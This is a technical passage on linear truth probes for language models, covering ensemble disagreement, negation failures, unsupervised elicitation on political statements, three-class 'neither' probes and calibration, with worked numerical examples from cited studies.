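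If probes trained on different prompts all read activations from one prompt, some are outside their training conditions, and part of their disagreement comes from that mismatch. If each probe instead reads the claim in its own prompt, the angle between the probes' weight vectors is irrelevant to how often they agree, because they read different activations. Two orthogonal probes can then agree on almost every claim if both are nearly perfect.

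Instructions can also help probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements without an instruction, but their mean AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96 with one. This did not extend to harder tasks. Under the bare prompt, a probe trained to judge counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82. Disagreement between probes on a hard claim may therefore reflect the prompt and the training task as much as any uncertainty about the claim.

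### When every member makes the same mistake

Members that share a flaw cause the opposite problem. The best-documented case is negation. In the same experiments, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A feature that tracks whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result, because it matches truth for plain statements and is the reverse of truth for negated ones.

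If an ensemble has one probe from each of these seven layers, and all seven return 0.95 for "The city of Paris is not in France," total uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the disagreement term is zero. Adding more resamples or more layers from the same range would only make the ensemble look more reliable.

Adding a probe from a middle layer, where the reversal disappears, helps somewhat. If that probe returns 0.05, the average is still wrong at 0.84, but disagreement rises to 0.35 bits, which might prompt someone to check the claim. Including negated statements in the training data is a better solution, but it requires knowing about the flaw, and the disagreement term does not help detect it.

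Bao and colleagues argue that the language model causes the failure on negation, which Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed on the probing methods. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. In the more capable models, the four types of probe performed almost equally well, so mixing types would probably add little variety to an ensemble.

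This suggests that unanimous mistakes about negation become rarer as models improve. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They also tested only one layer per model. Since the reversal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the layer, some of the failures in weaker models might have disappeared at deeper layers.

### The language model's own answer as a member

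A language model's answer to a question is another estimate of the truth, so it can be compared or averaged with a probe's estimate. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how the two disagree in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old models. Some researchers had described a model as lying when its answer was wrong but a probe on its activations was right. To test this description, Liu and colleagues checked how confident the model and the probe each were.

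Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and SciQ, a set of science questions. In most mismatches, the probe or the answer had low confidence. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people and things, had a significant number of cases in which the probe was right and the answer wrong, both with high confidence. CREAK also had many probe errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and expected better prompts to change the counts, especially on CREAK.

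The disagreement term is much larger when two predictions confidently contradict each other than when they differ but one is uncertain, as was the case with the human and belief probes. A weighted average of the probe and the model's answer beat the probe alone in four of six tests. On SciQ with GPT-J, the answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%, so the probe and the answers were each correct on some questions that the other got wrong.

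No later work appears to have repeated this count on newer models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) is a related study of five models. It inserts a wrong intermediate answer into a multi-step problem and trains a probe to detect it, and in one condition it also asks the model to state its confidence. It does not measure how often a confident probe contradicts a confident answer on ordinary questions.

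## Statements with no settled truth value

Apart from the artificially flipped labels, every claim so far had a right answer, and an output of 0.5 meant that the probes had not found it. Some statements have no agreed right answer. For the statement "The state should tax inheritances more heavily", 0.5 is a better output than 0.95, because 0.95 presents an opinion as a fact. A good probe would give probabilities near 0 or 1 for factual claims that the language model can evaluate, and intermediate ones for opinions.

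### Maths solutions mixed with political opinions

Canavan and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call "impossible tasks". They mixed correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems with political statements typical of liberals or conservatives. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to help turn the political statements into answers to questions. These answers contain only claims that nobody could objectively mark as right or wrong. One question is how the law should treat the right to bear arms.

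The goal was a very high score for correct solutions, a very low score for incorrect ones and an intermediate score for political statements. All methods used Llama 3.1 70B. Some had no labels, and others had labels only from an easier task, such as comparing two numbers. None had information about which statements were political.

The scores are not probabilities. A probe's score is a projection onto its direction, and a prompting method's score is the difference between the log-probabilities of two answer words. No fixed number therefore stands for "unsure", so Canavan and colleagues compare how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of statement. Let G be the scores on maths solutions, P the scores on political statements, and X a mixture that draws from both equally often. Their measure is

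relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

and μ_G and μ_P are the two mean scores. Relative confidence is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from differences among the maths solutions. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a method scores every correct solution +1 and every incorrect one −1, with equal numbers of each, so that Var(G) is 1.

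| Scores on political statements | Relative confidence |
| --- | --- |
| All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at +0.5, half at −0.5 | 80% |
| All at +1 | 67% |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | 50% |
| All at +3 | 18% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two means are equal, a value below 60% implies that the standard deviation of the political scores is more than 82% of that of the maths scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the methods were often at least as confident on politics as on maths.

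A value above 60% would not have shown that a method succeeded either. A method that scores every political opinion like a correct maths solution gets 67%, because its political scores don't vary. Ruling this out requires reporting the mean political score alongside the measure.

### How the methods failed

Contrast-consistent search mostly separated the maths solutions from the political statements. One likely reason is that its normalisation uses the same two means for both kinds of statement. If adding the answer word changes the activations differently after a maths solution than after a political statement, a constant difference remains, with opposite signs for maths and politics. A probe along that direction can classify every maths solution as true and every political statement as false. Its loss is low because its answers within each pair are consistent and confident. This resembles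 Laurito and colleagues' explanation for the words "Banana" and "Shed". Normalising each cluster separately might help here too, although it helped little with the professor's quoted answer.

An ensemble of principal components, weighted by performance on the easier task, failed in a different way. It spread political scores less widely, but that is of little use because it did not rank right maths solutions above wrong ones well enough.

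Bootstrapped few-shot prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident on politics, where it ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct. In this method, the language model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt as if they were correct, and the cycle repeats. A slight initial preference for liberal answers could produce this result by growing with each round.

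The successful comparison was a linear probe trained with labels, which had a target of 1 for correct solutions, 0 for incorrect ones and 0.5 for political statements. For a target of 0.5, the training loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The effect is the same as including each political statement twice, once with the label "true" and once with "false". A single coin-flip label would be more dangerous, because the probe could fit the result of the flip.

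The labelled probe's success shows that the activations of Llama 3.1 70B contain a direction along which correct and incorrect maths solutions lie far apart and political statements lie near the middle. It does not show that the model represents which statements lack a truth value, because maths solutions and political opinions also differ in vocabulary, length and style. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. A harder test would combine opinions and facts about the same subject, such as whether a country should restrict gun ownership and whether it did so in a given year.

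### Unsure members and opposed members

Relative confidence uses only an ensemble's combined score, so it does not distinguish members with uncertain scores from members with confident scores that cancel out. Suppose every member returns 0.95 for correct solutions and 0.05 for incorrect ones. On political statements, half the members return 0.95 for liberal opinions and 0.05 for conservative ones, and the other half do the reverse. The average on every political statement is 0.5, so the ensemble has a perfect relative confidence of 100%, even though every member scores opinions as confidently as facts. If the dataset has equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, each member on its own has a relative confidence of only 50%.

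The majority rule for setting signs makes this kind of cancellation less likely. If political statements make up much of the training data, the rule will tend to reverse probes until they favour the same side. Reversing probes helps when they are reversed copies of a truth probe, but on political statements it can turn a split ensemble into one with a unanimous partisan bias.

Canavan and colleagues published their code and data, so a researcher could calculate the expected-entropy and disagreement terms for the same statements. What follows is a proposed analysis, not a result. The researcher would first store every member's score sₘ separately and convert it into a probability:

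pₘ = sigmoid(aₘ sₘ + cₘ)

The constants aₘ and cₘ come from a logistic regression on labelled maths solutions, which sets each member's sign and scale without using the political statements. The researcher would then calculate both terms for each remaining statement and average each term separately for correct solutions, incorrect solutions and political opinions.

If every member of the ensemble assigns political opinions a probability near 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty on them will be expected entropy. If some members assign an opinion a probability near 0 and others near 1, most of the uncertainty will be disagreement. If all members assign it a probability near 0, or all near 1, both terms will be low.

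A member with no information about maths would get an aₘ close to zero and return about 0.5 for everything, including opinions. Its scores on political statements would look suitably uncertain only because it scores everything about the same. The analysis should therefore leave out members that rank the maths solutions poorly, which may exclude most of the random directions in an ensemble of 128.

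The political dataset also records whether each statement is liberal or conservative. If disagreement is high, the researcher can check how well each member's outputs separate liberal statements from conservative ones. An AUROC near 1 for some members and near 0 for others would mean that some score liberal statements higher and others score conservative statements higher. Values near 0.5 for all members would suggest that the disagreement has another cause, such as statement length.

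Even with these numbers, the conventional reading of the two terms does not fit political opinions. A political opinion has no trusted label that could show which member is correct, or whose variation the expected-entropy term could measure. The terms still describe how the members' outputs are distributed, but they can't be used to identify what kind of knowledge is missing.

### Probes with a separate output for doubt

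Another approach is to give the probe a third class instead of using 0.5 for this purpose. The 2023 workshop paper *Does It Know?* does this with uncertainty-detecting CCS, which trains on unlabelled text and classifies statements as true, false or uncertain. Any loss with an "uncertain" class has to prevent the probe from classifying every statement as uncertain, much as the confidence loss prevents an ordinary CCS probe from always returning 0.5.

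The paper uses the new class as a filter, and discarding the statements that the probe labels uncertain raised accuracy on the rest across several models and tasks. To test the uncertain class, the paper introduces a small dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. Statements from articles dated after a model's training data ends describe events that the model could not have read about. These statements are still true or false, so they test for missing knowledge rather than a missing truth value.

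In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use labelled data to train a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. For the "neither" class, they wanted statements that no language model could have learned about, so they generated names from the letter patterns of real ones. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their three datasets cover city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, and each contains between 1,000 and 3,500 "neither" statements.

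Their probe reads the activations at every token instead of only the last one. Training has several steps:

1. For each class, an initial classifier learns to separate statements of that class from all others. It treats a statement as a set of tokens, at least one of which should carry the signal for the class.
2. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens, but only those in the part that completes the statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
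3. A linear classifier then trains on the selected tokens as positive examples and all other tokens as negative ones.
4. A final step rescales the scores of the three classifiers and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

These probabilities need not be calibrated, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction, which uses a separate labelled set to decide when the probe should abstain. For each possible label y, they calculate how poorly it fits:

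(1 − (p_y − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

With probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the values are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The threshold is set so that 90% of the correct labels in the separate set have values below it. If exactly one label has a value below the threshold, the probe returns that label, and otherwise it abstains. For new statements from the same distribution, the correct label's value is below the threshold at least 90% of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe this as a 90% chance that each accepted prediction is correct, which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

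Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives their results for the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B on word definitions. The mean-difference probe is a common linear probe based on the average activations of true and false statements. They did not train it on the "neither" class, so they used conformal prediction to assign statements to that class when the probe's score did not support a clear label.

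| Method | True statements labelled correctly | False statements labelled correctly | "Neither" statements labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model directly | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Mean-difference probe | 81% | 85% | 7% |
| Three-class probe | 86% | 86% | 98% |

The mean-difference probe labelled 31% of the statements about invented words true, 62% false and the remaining 7% "neither". It also labelled 10% of the true statements and 7% of the false ones "neither", so it used that label no more often for invented words than for real ones. An intermediate output from an ordinary probe therefore did not indicate that the model had never seen the words. In a revised abstract, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that common probing methods sometimes do worse than asking the model directly.

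The three-class probe also transferred to other subjects, though unevenly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on word definitions averaged 0.87 on their own subject, 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on drugs. Probes trained on cities scored 0.96 on cities but about 0.63 on the other two subjects. All three datasets use invented names for the "neither" class, so these figures don't show whether the probe transfers to statements that are in doubt for other reasons.

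Adding another class also changes how an ensemble's uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Each of the following ensembles gives true and false equal probability, so a two-class summary would be 0.5 for all of them.

| Members' probabilities for true, false and neither | Total uncertainty (bits) | Expected-entropy term | Disagreement term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
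| All at 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Half at 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and half at 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

When the members agree that a statement is neither true nor false, total uncertainty is fairly low, because each member confidently predicts "neither" instead of splitting its probability between true and false.

### What a "neither" class merges

At least three different situations can lead to that prediction:

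| Reason for doubt | Example | Is there a correct label? | What could remove the doubt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | An olive is a fruit. | Not under everyday usage, on which people differ | A more precise definition |
| No truth value | A request, an unfinished sentence or, on many views, a political opinion | No | Nothing, unless someone turns it into a factual claim |
| The model's ignorance | A report of an election held after training ended | Yes | A newer model or a reliable source |

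Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list several possible reasons for a probe output of 0.5. The language model may lack knowledge, the probe may need more training, or the text may be a request or a fragment such as "Boston is in". They call uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge aleatoric and uncertainty from the probe's lack of training epistemic. This makes sense if the language model is fixed, because more labels for the probe can't add knowledge that the activations don't contain. If the language model can be retrained, the uncertainty from its lack of knowledge is also epistemic.

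Their "neither" class again includes statements for several different reasons. They define a statement as neither true nor false for a model if the model's knowledge gives both the statement and its negation less support than some threshold above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the class includes a statement with support of 0.8 whose negation has 0.2, which most people would call probably true. It also includes cases where both have support of 0.5, as one might expect from ignorance, and cases where both have 0.05, as one might expect if neither has a truth value. When they ask the model directly, they offer separate options for insufficient knowledge and ambiguity, but add the two probabilities together.

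If the researcher stores a CCS probe's two probabilities separately, the probe's output could in principle distinguish 0.5 for each answer from 0.05 for each, which would indicate that neither answer is true. However, the consistency loss heavily penalises 0.05 for both answers, so training discourages this output.

Invented names are also an imperfect example of ignorance. The model has never seen Staakess, but there is no fact about Staakess to learn, and philosophers disagree about whether statements about nonexistent things are false or have no truth value. The probe may mostly detect unfamiliarity. The "neither" signal sometimes appeared as soon as an invented name did, before the statement was complete, and it was often strong in early layers. In Llama 3 8B, statements about moniliasis, a real infection, also fell close to the "neither" region. A political opinion consists of familiar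 words, so a probe trained on invented names could easily label it true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their datasets do not cover opinions.

Merging the reasons for doubt can still be useful. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) argues that combining several kinds of uncertainty into one, through instruction tuning or by training a special token for "I don't know", helps to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. The reason for the doubt may not matter when deciding which answers to withhold, but it does when deciding whether to look for a label, rewrite the statement or stop treating it as a factual question. A direct test would train the "neither" class on invented names, then report results separately for vague claims, political opinions and recent events.

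## Questions with several correct answers: a test of the disagreement term

Political opinions have no correct probability to check an ensemble against, and for most factual claims the correct probability is unknown. Questions with several correct answers are easier to check, because the share of each answer in written text gives a rough target. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) estimated such targets in *The Illusion of Certainty* and tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where its average is wrong. Their ensemble consists of whole language models instead of truth probes, but their study appears to be the closest test available.

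### Estimating the correct frequencies

Tomov and colleagues started from MAQA and AmbigQA, two existing sets of questions with several answers. For each answer, they counted the passages in English Wikipedia that contain both the answer and a keyword from the question. A language model then checked whether each passage supports the relevant fact, because many passages mention Steve Jobs and Apple without covering who founded the company. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The new datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

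The idea is that a perfectly trained model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and Wikipedia stands in for that text. Counts from two other collections of text gave similar probabilities. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as training data grows. The target is also stricter than factual accuracy, since a model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong about the film but is far from the target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

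Let p* be the target distribution and p̄ the ensemble's averaged distribution. Tomov and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of p* and epistemic uncertainty as KL(p* ‖ p̄), which is the error of the average and can't be calculated without p*. The test is whether the disagreement term, which requires only the members' outputs, can predict that error.

### Results close to guessing

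The ensemble consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For comparison, Tomov and colleagues tested four methods that use a single model's answers, including semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. They also trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict epistemic uncertainty from a model's activations at the last token of the question. These predictors estimate the size of an error, so they are not truth probes.

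The table gives the probability that a method ranks two questions in the correct order of epistemic uncertainty; random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three models. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions with one correct answer each.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
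| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement was one of the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA*. All methods did worse on questions with several correct answers. Scores were somewhat higher on AmbigQA* than on MAQA*, which may be partly because many AmbigQA* questions have one dominant answer.

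Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*, although it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and produce arbitrary ones, so high entropy and large errors occur together. A larger model may have high entropy because it knows several correct answers.

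They conclude from the probe results that the activations contain no additional information about epistemic uncertainty. That is a strong conclusion to draw from linear probes and small networks that read one token. MAQA* has only 468 questions, and the probes did slightly better on it than most other methods.

### Why disagreement can rank errors backwards

When a question has only one correct answer, the error of the average is −log₂ of the probability it gives to that answer. Disagreement can't exceed total uncertainty, so high disagreement means the average spreads its probability over several answers. At most one of them is correct, so the error must be substantial.

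This argument fails when several answers are correct, because an average that is spread over them may be exactly right. Suppose three models answer the *Frozen* question:

| Probability of "Elsa" in the three models | Average | Disagreement (bits) | Error of the average (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.001 |

Disagreement ranks these two ensembles in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, however much an ensemble's members disagree, the target could equal their average, which would make the error zero. They also prove that the error cannot be computed from the average alone.

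These proofs show only what is possible, which may not be typical. The disagreement term is the mean over the members of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), which is the error the averaged distribution p̄ would have if member m's distribution were the target. Disagreement is therefore the expected error of p̄ if the target is equally likely to be any member's distribution. The result on MAQA* suggests that this assumption was badly wrong for these three models. One likely reason is that the instruction-tuned versions gave nearly all their probability to a single answer on most questions, so none of their distributions resembled a target that splits probability 0.67 and 0.33 between two answers.

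### What carries over to truth probes

Turning the questions in these datasets into claims removes the ambiguity. "Elsa is a princess in *Frozen*" and "Anna is a princess in *Frozen*" are both true, and a good truth probe should return a probability near 1 for each. The low scores on MAQA* therefore do not predict how an ensemble of truth probes would do on ordinary factual claims, which are more like the questions in TriviaQA, where disagreement worked well.

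The argument for questions with a single correct answer also applies to truth probes. If an ensemble of probes has a disagreement of 0.71 bits, its average probability for the correct label is at most about 0.80. Low disagreement, however, implies an accurate average only if the probes are usually confident and right. Disagreement is zero when all the probes return 0.5, and 0.71 bits when half return 0.95 and half return 0.05. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the error and the total uncertainty are both 1 bit. Dividing total uncertainty into disagreement and the average uncertainty of the individual probes therefore does not help predict how wrong the ensemble's average is.

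The proofs about several correct answers apply when a layer's activations don't determine whether a claim is true, so that the correct probability is 0.5. If confident probes then split evenly between true and false, as restarts of contrast-consistent search can, their average is exactly correct even though the disagreement term is large.

### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer and colleagues object to the disagreement term on theoretical grounds. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing about the correct probability, a state they represent by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

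If a very large ensemble's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averaged output is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. The mean of −p ln p over this range is 1/4, and the mean of −(1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the same. The expected-entropy term is the sum of these, half a nat or 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for disagreement.

Now suppose that half the members return 0 and the other half return 1. The average is again 0.5, but each member's entropy is zero, so disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum. These members represent a learner who knows that the label is fixed but not which label it is. By this measure, the better-informed learner has more than three times as much epistemic uncertainty.

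Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They also object that the formula sets aleatoric uncertainty at 0.72 bits when there is no data, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. They think ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both start at the same maximum. That would leave nothing for aleatoric uncertainty, so the total could not simply be the sum of the two parts.

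In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) defend the ranking of conflict above ignorance. They imagine a machine that shows a red or green light at the press of a button. Someone who knows that the colour never changes, but has not yet pressed the button, should give equal weight to probabilities of 0 and 1 for green. These predictions are as far apart as possible, and one press removes all the uncertainty. They argue that the size of the differences between possible models matters for predictions, not the number of models.

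The two cases also differ in what we can learn from a single label. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the first light is green, the probability that the next one is green rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning the rest takes many presses. The disagreement term measures the information in the next label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues wanted when choosing examples to label. Repeated trusted labels for one factual claim would all be the same, so for truth probes the information in one label is usually the relevant quantity.

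It is also debatable whether an even spread represents complete ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a cube with an unknown side length. An even spread over lengths implies an uneven spread over volumes, although someone who knows nothing about the length also knows nothing about the volume. Similarly, an even spread over a probe's probabilities implies an uneven spread over its logits, with 46% of them between −1 and 1.

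For a claim with a settled truth value, the correct probability given all the facts is either 0 or 1, so complete ignorance about the claim looks like Wimmer and colleagues' case of conflict. The objection is stronger for a probe restricted to one layer, where frequencies between 0 and 1 are possible. It is also stronger against anyone who reports the disagreement term as the amount a probe doesn't know.

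### Two alternative measures

Schweighofer and colleagues propose comparing the members with each other instead of with their average:

K = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(pₘ ‖ pₙ)

Their reason is that the average may not match any plausible model, so it is a poor substitute for the true model. K equals the disagreement term plus the mean of KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ), so it is never smaller than disagreement. For yes-or-no claims, K in nats is also the covariance between the members' probabilities and their logits. In the 0.8/0.2 ensemble, each probability differs from the mean by 0.3 and each logit by 1.39, so K is 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42 nats, or 0.60 bits.

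The other alternative splits the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), and takes the variance of the members' outputs, (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)², as its epistemic term. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) develops this split for each label separately. All four ensembles in the table average 0.5, so each has a total variance of 0.25.

| Members' outputs | Disagreement term (bits) | Pairwise divergence K (bits) | Variance of the outputs |
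| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.083 |
| Half at 0.8, half at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.91 | 0.203 |
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0.25 |

Both alternatives rank confident conflict above ignorance, so neither meets Wimmer and colleagues' demand, which Sale and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) write that the variance split avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues identified, including this one, but the table contradicts that.

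The variance split does solve a different problem, which is that the same gap between two members can produce different amounts of disagreement. Disagreement is 0.03 bits when the members return 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.06 bits when they return 0.75 and 0.95. The variance is 0.01 in both cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose, because a label distinguishes 0.75 from 0.95 better than it distinguishes 0.4 from 0.6.

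Another of Wimmer and colleagues' objections appears to be mistaken. They claim that disagreement can fall when the members' outputs spread out around an unchanged average, but their example compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5. Spreading the outputs around the same average leaves total uncertainty unchanged and can only lower the mean entropy, because entropy is a concave function, so disagreement rises.

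Unlike the disagreement term, the pairwise measure K distinguishes an even spread from the 0.8/0.2 ensemble. But K has no upper limit, so it depends heavily on extreme outputs. If the members at 0.95 and 0.05 move to 0.999 and 0.001, disagreement rises from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, while K rises from 1.91 to 4.97. A truth probe's regularisation partly determines how extreme its outputs are, so K would often reflect the choice of regularisation. When members nearly agree, K is about twice the disagreement term, and the two rank claims almost identically.

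Schweighofer and colleagues tested K on image classifiers. One of their ensembles is fairly similar to an ensemble of linear probes, because it consists of ten final layers on top of one network's fixed features. With this ensemble, K distinguished misclassified from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.661 for the disagreement term. Total uncertainty did better than both, at 0.910. With an ensemble of ten different networks, the disagreement term did slightly better than K, at 0.808 against 0.795.

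Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the epistemic and aleatoric terms from a proper scoring rule. They think arguing over axioms is the wrong way to choose a measure. Logarithmic loss leads to the disagreement term and squared error leads to the variance split, so the measures differ because the two losses penalize mistakes differently. The derivation also includes a third term, the distance between the average and the truth, which nobody can calculate from the members' outputs alone.

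### What an ensemble can and cannot reveal

All three measures are zero when every member makes the same mistake, as the early-layer probes did on negated statements. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of the epistemic uncertainty an ensemble misses in this way. Their ensembles predict the next token of a text. Even a perfect model would have some loss on this task, because many continuations are possible. They treat the rest of a model's loss as epistemic uncertainty, provided that the model is well calibrated, and divide it into two parts:

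- The visible part is the members' mean loss minus the loss of their combined prediction.
- The invisible part is the loss of the combined prediction minus the loss of a perfect model.

The same division works for truth probes. The table applies it to a true claim, for which a perfect probe would have no loss.

| Members' outputs | Members' mean loss (bits) | Visible part | Invisible part | Disagreement term |
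| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All at 0.05 | 4.32 | 0 | 4.32 | 0 |

The visible part is the loss that combining the members removes, so an ensemble with a large visible part can still have a large error after its members are combined. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly combine predictions by averaging log-probabilities, which for yes-or-no claims means averaging logits. In these three ensembles, averaging logits gives the same result as averaging probabilities.

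They compared members within several families of open models and trained their own small models that predict text character by character. The visible part shrank slowly with model size N, roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part shrank faster in every family. The fitted exponents for one family, DataDecide trained on the C4 web text, imply that a tenfold increase in size would reduce the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. In ensembles of larger models, the visible part would therefore make up a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty, even though the members agree more. The size of this effect depends on an estimate of the perfect model's loss, which is quite uncertain, and with some estimates the share hardly grows.

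Additional training data had less effect than expected under the usual interpretation of disagreement. Among the character-level models, the visible part changed little once the training text exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. So disagreement between separately trained models is not always uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove.

Next-token prediction, like MAQA*, has many correct answers, yet Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found disagreement informative. In the larger public models, it predicted epistemic uncertainty better than one model's entropy or a linear probe did. The results probably differ partly because the two studies predicted different errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predicted the members' error, measured against a larger reference model, and disagreement is a component of that error. Tomov and colleagues predicted the error that remains after averaging the members.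 Their ensemble also mixed three unrelated models, while most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' ensembles contained models that differed only in their random seeds.

The visible part also depends on how much training the members share. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained several models from a common checkpoint, the visible part was much smaller than for independently trained models. Their fitted formula implies that it shrinks by about 63% if the models separate halfway through training and by about 82% if they separate only for the last tenth. Using low-rank adapters on a late checkpoint reduced the visible part by a further factor of two to four. A penalty that pushed the members apart increased it but made each member worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. This supports the doubts about the penalty that Riaz and colleagues used on their adapters.

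Truth probes on one language model all depend on the same training. Refitting them can reveal uncertainty about the weight vector w, but not about facts that the model never learned or learned wrongly. Adding probes that read a second, independently trained model could reveal some of those errors, though Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test this. Two models trained on much of the same text would still share many of its misconceptions.

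## Why a calibrated 0.5 does not show which kind of doubt it is

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the disagreement term is zero, but a comparison with trusted labels can still expose the mistake. The usual comparison is a test of calibration. An averaged output is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the claims that receive it are true:

P(claim is true | p̄ = p) = p

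Researchers usually show this in a reliability diagram. They sort labelled claims into bins by output, for example ten bins of equal width, and plot the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's mean output. If the outputs are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If the outputs are too high, the points fall below it. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

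*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses such a diagram to compare a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model states in words. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, and the stated probabilities had an error of 0.093. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, its answers were correct only 70% of the time. Yet both had AUROCs of about 0.76, meaning they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about equally well, so good ranking does not imply good calibration.

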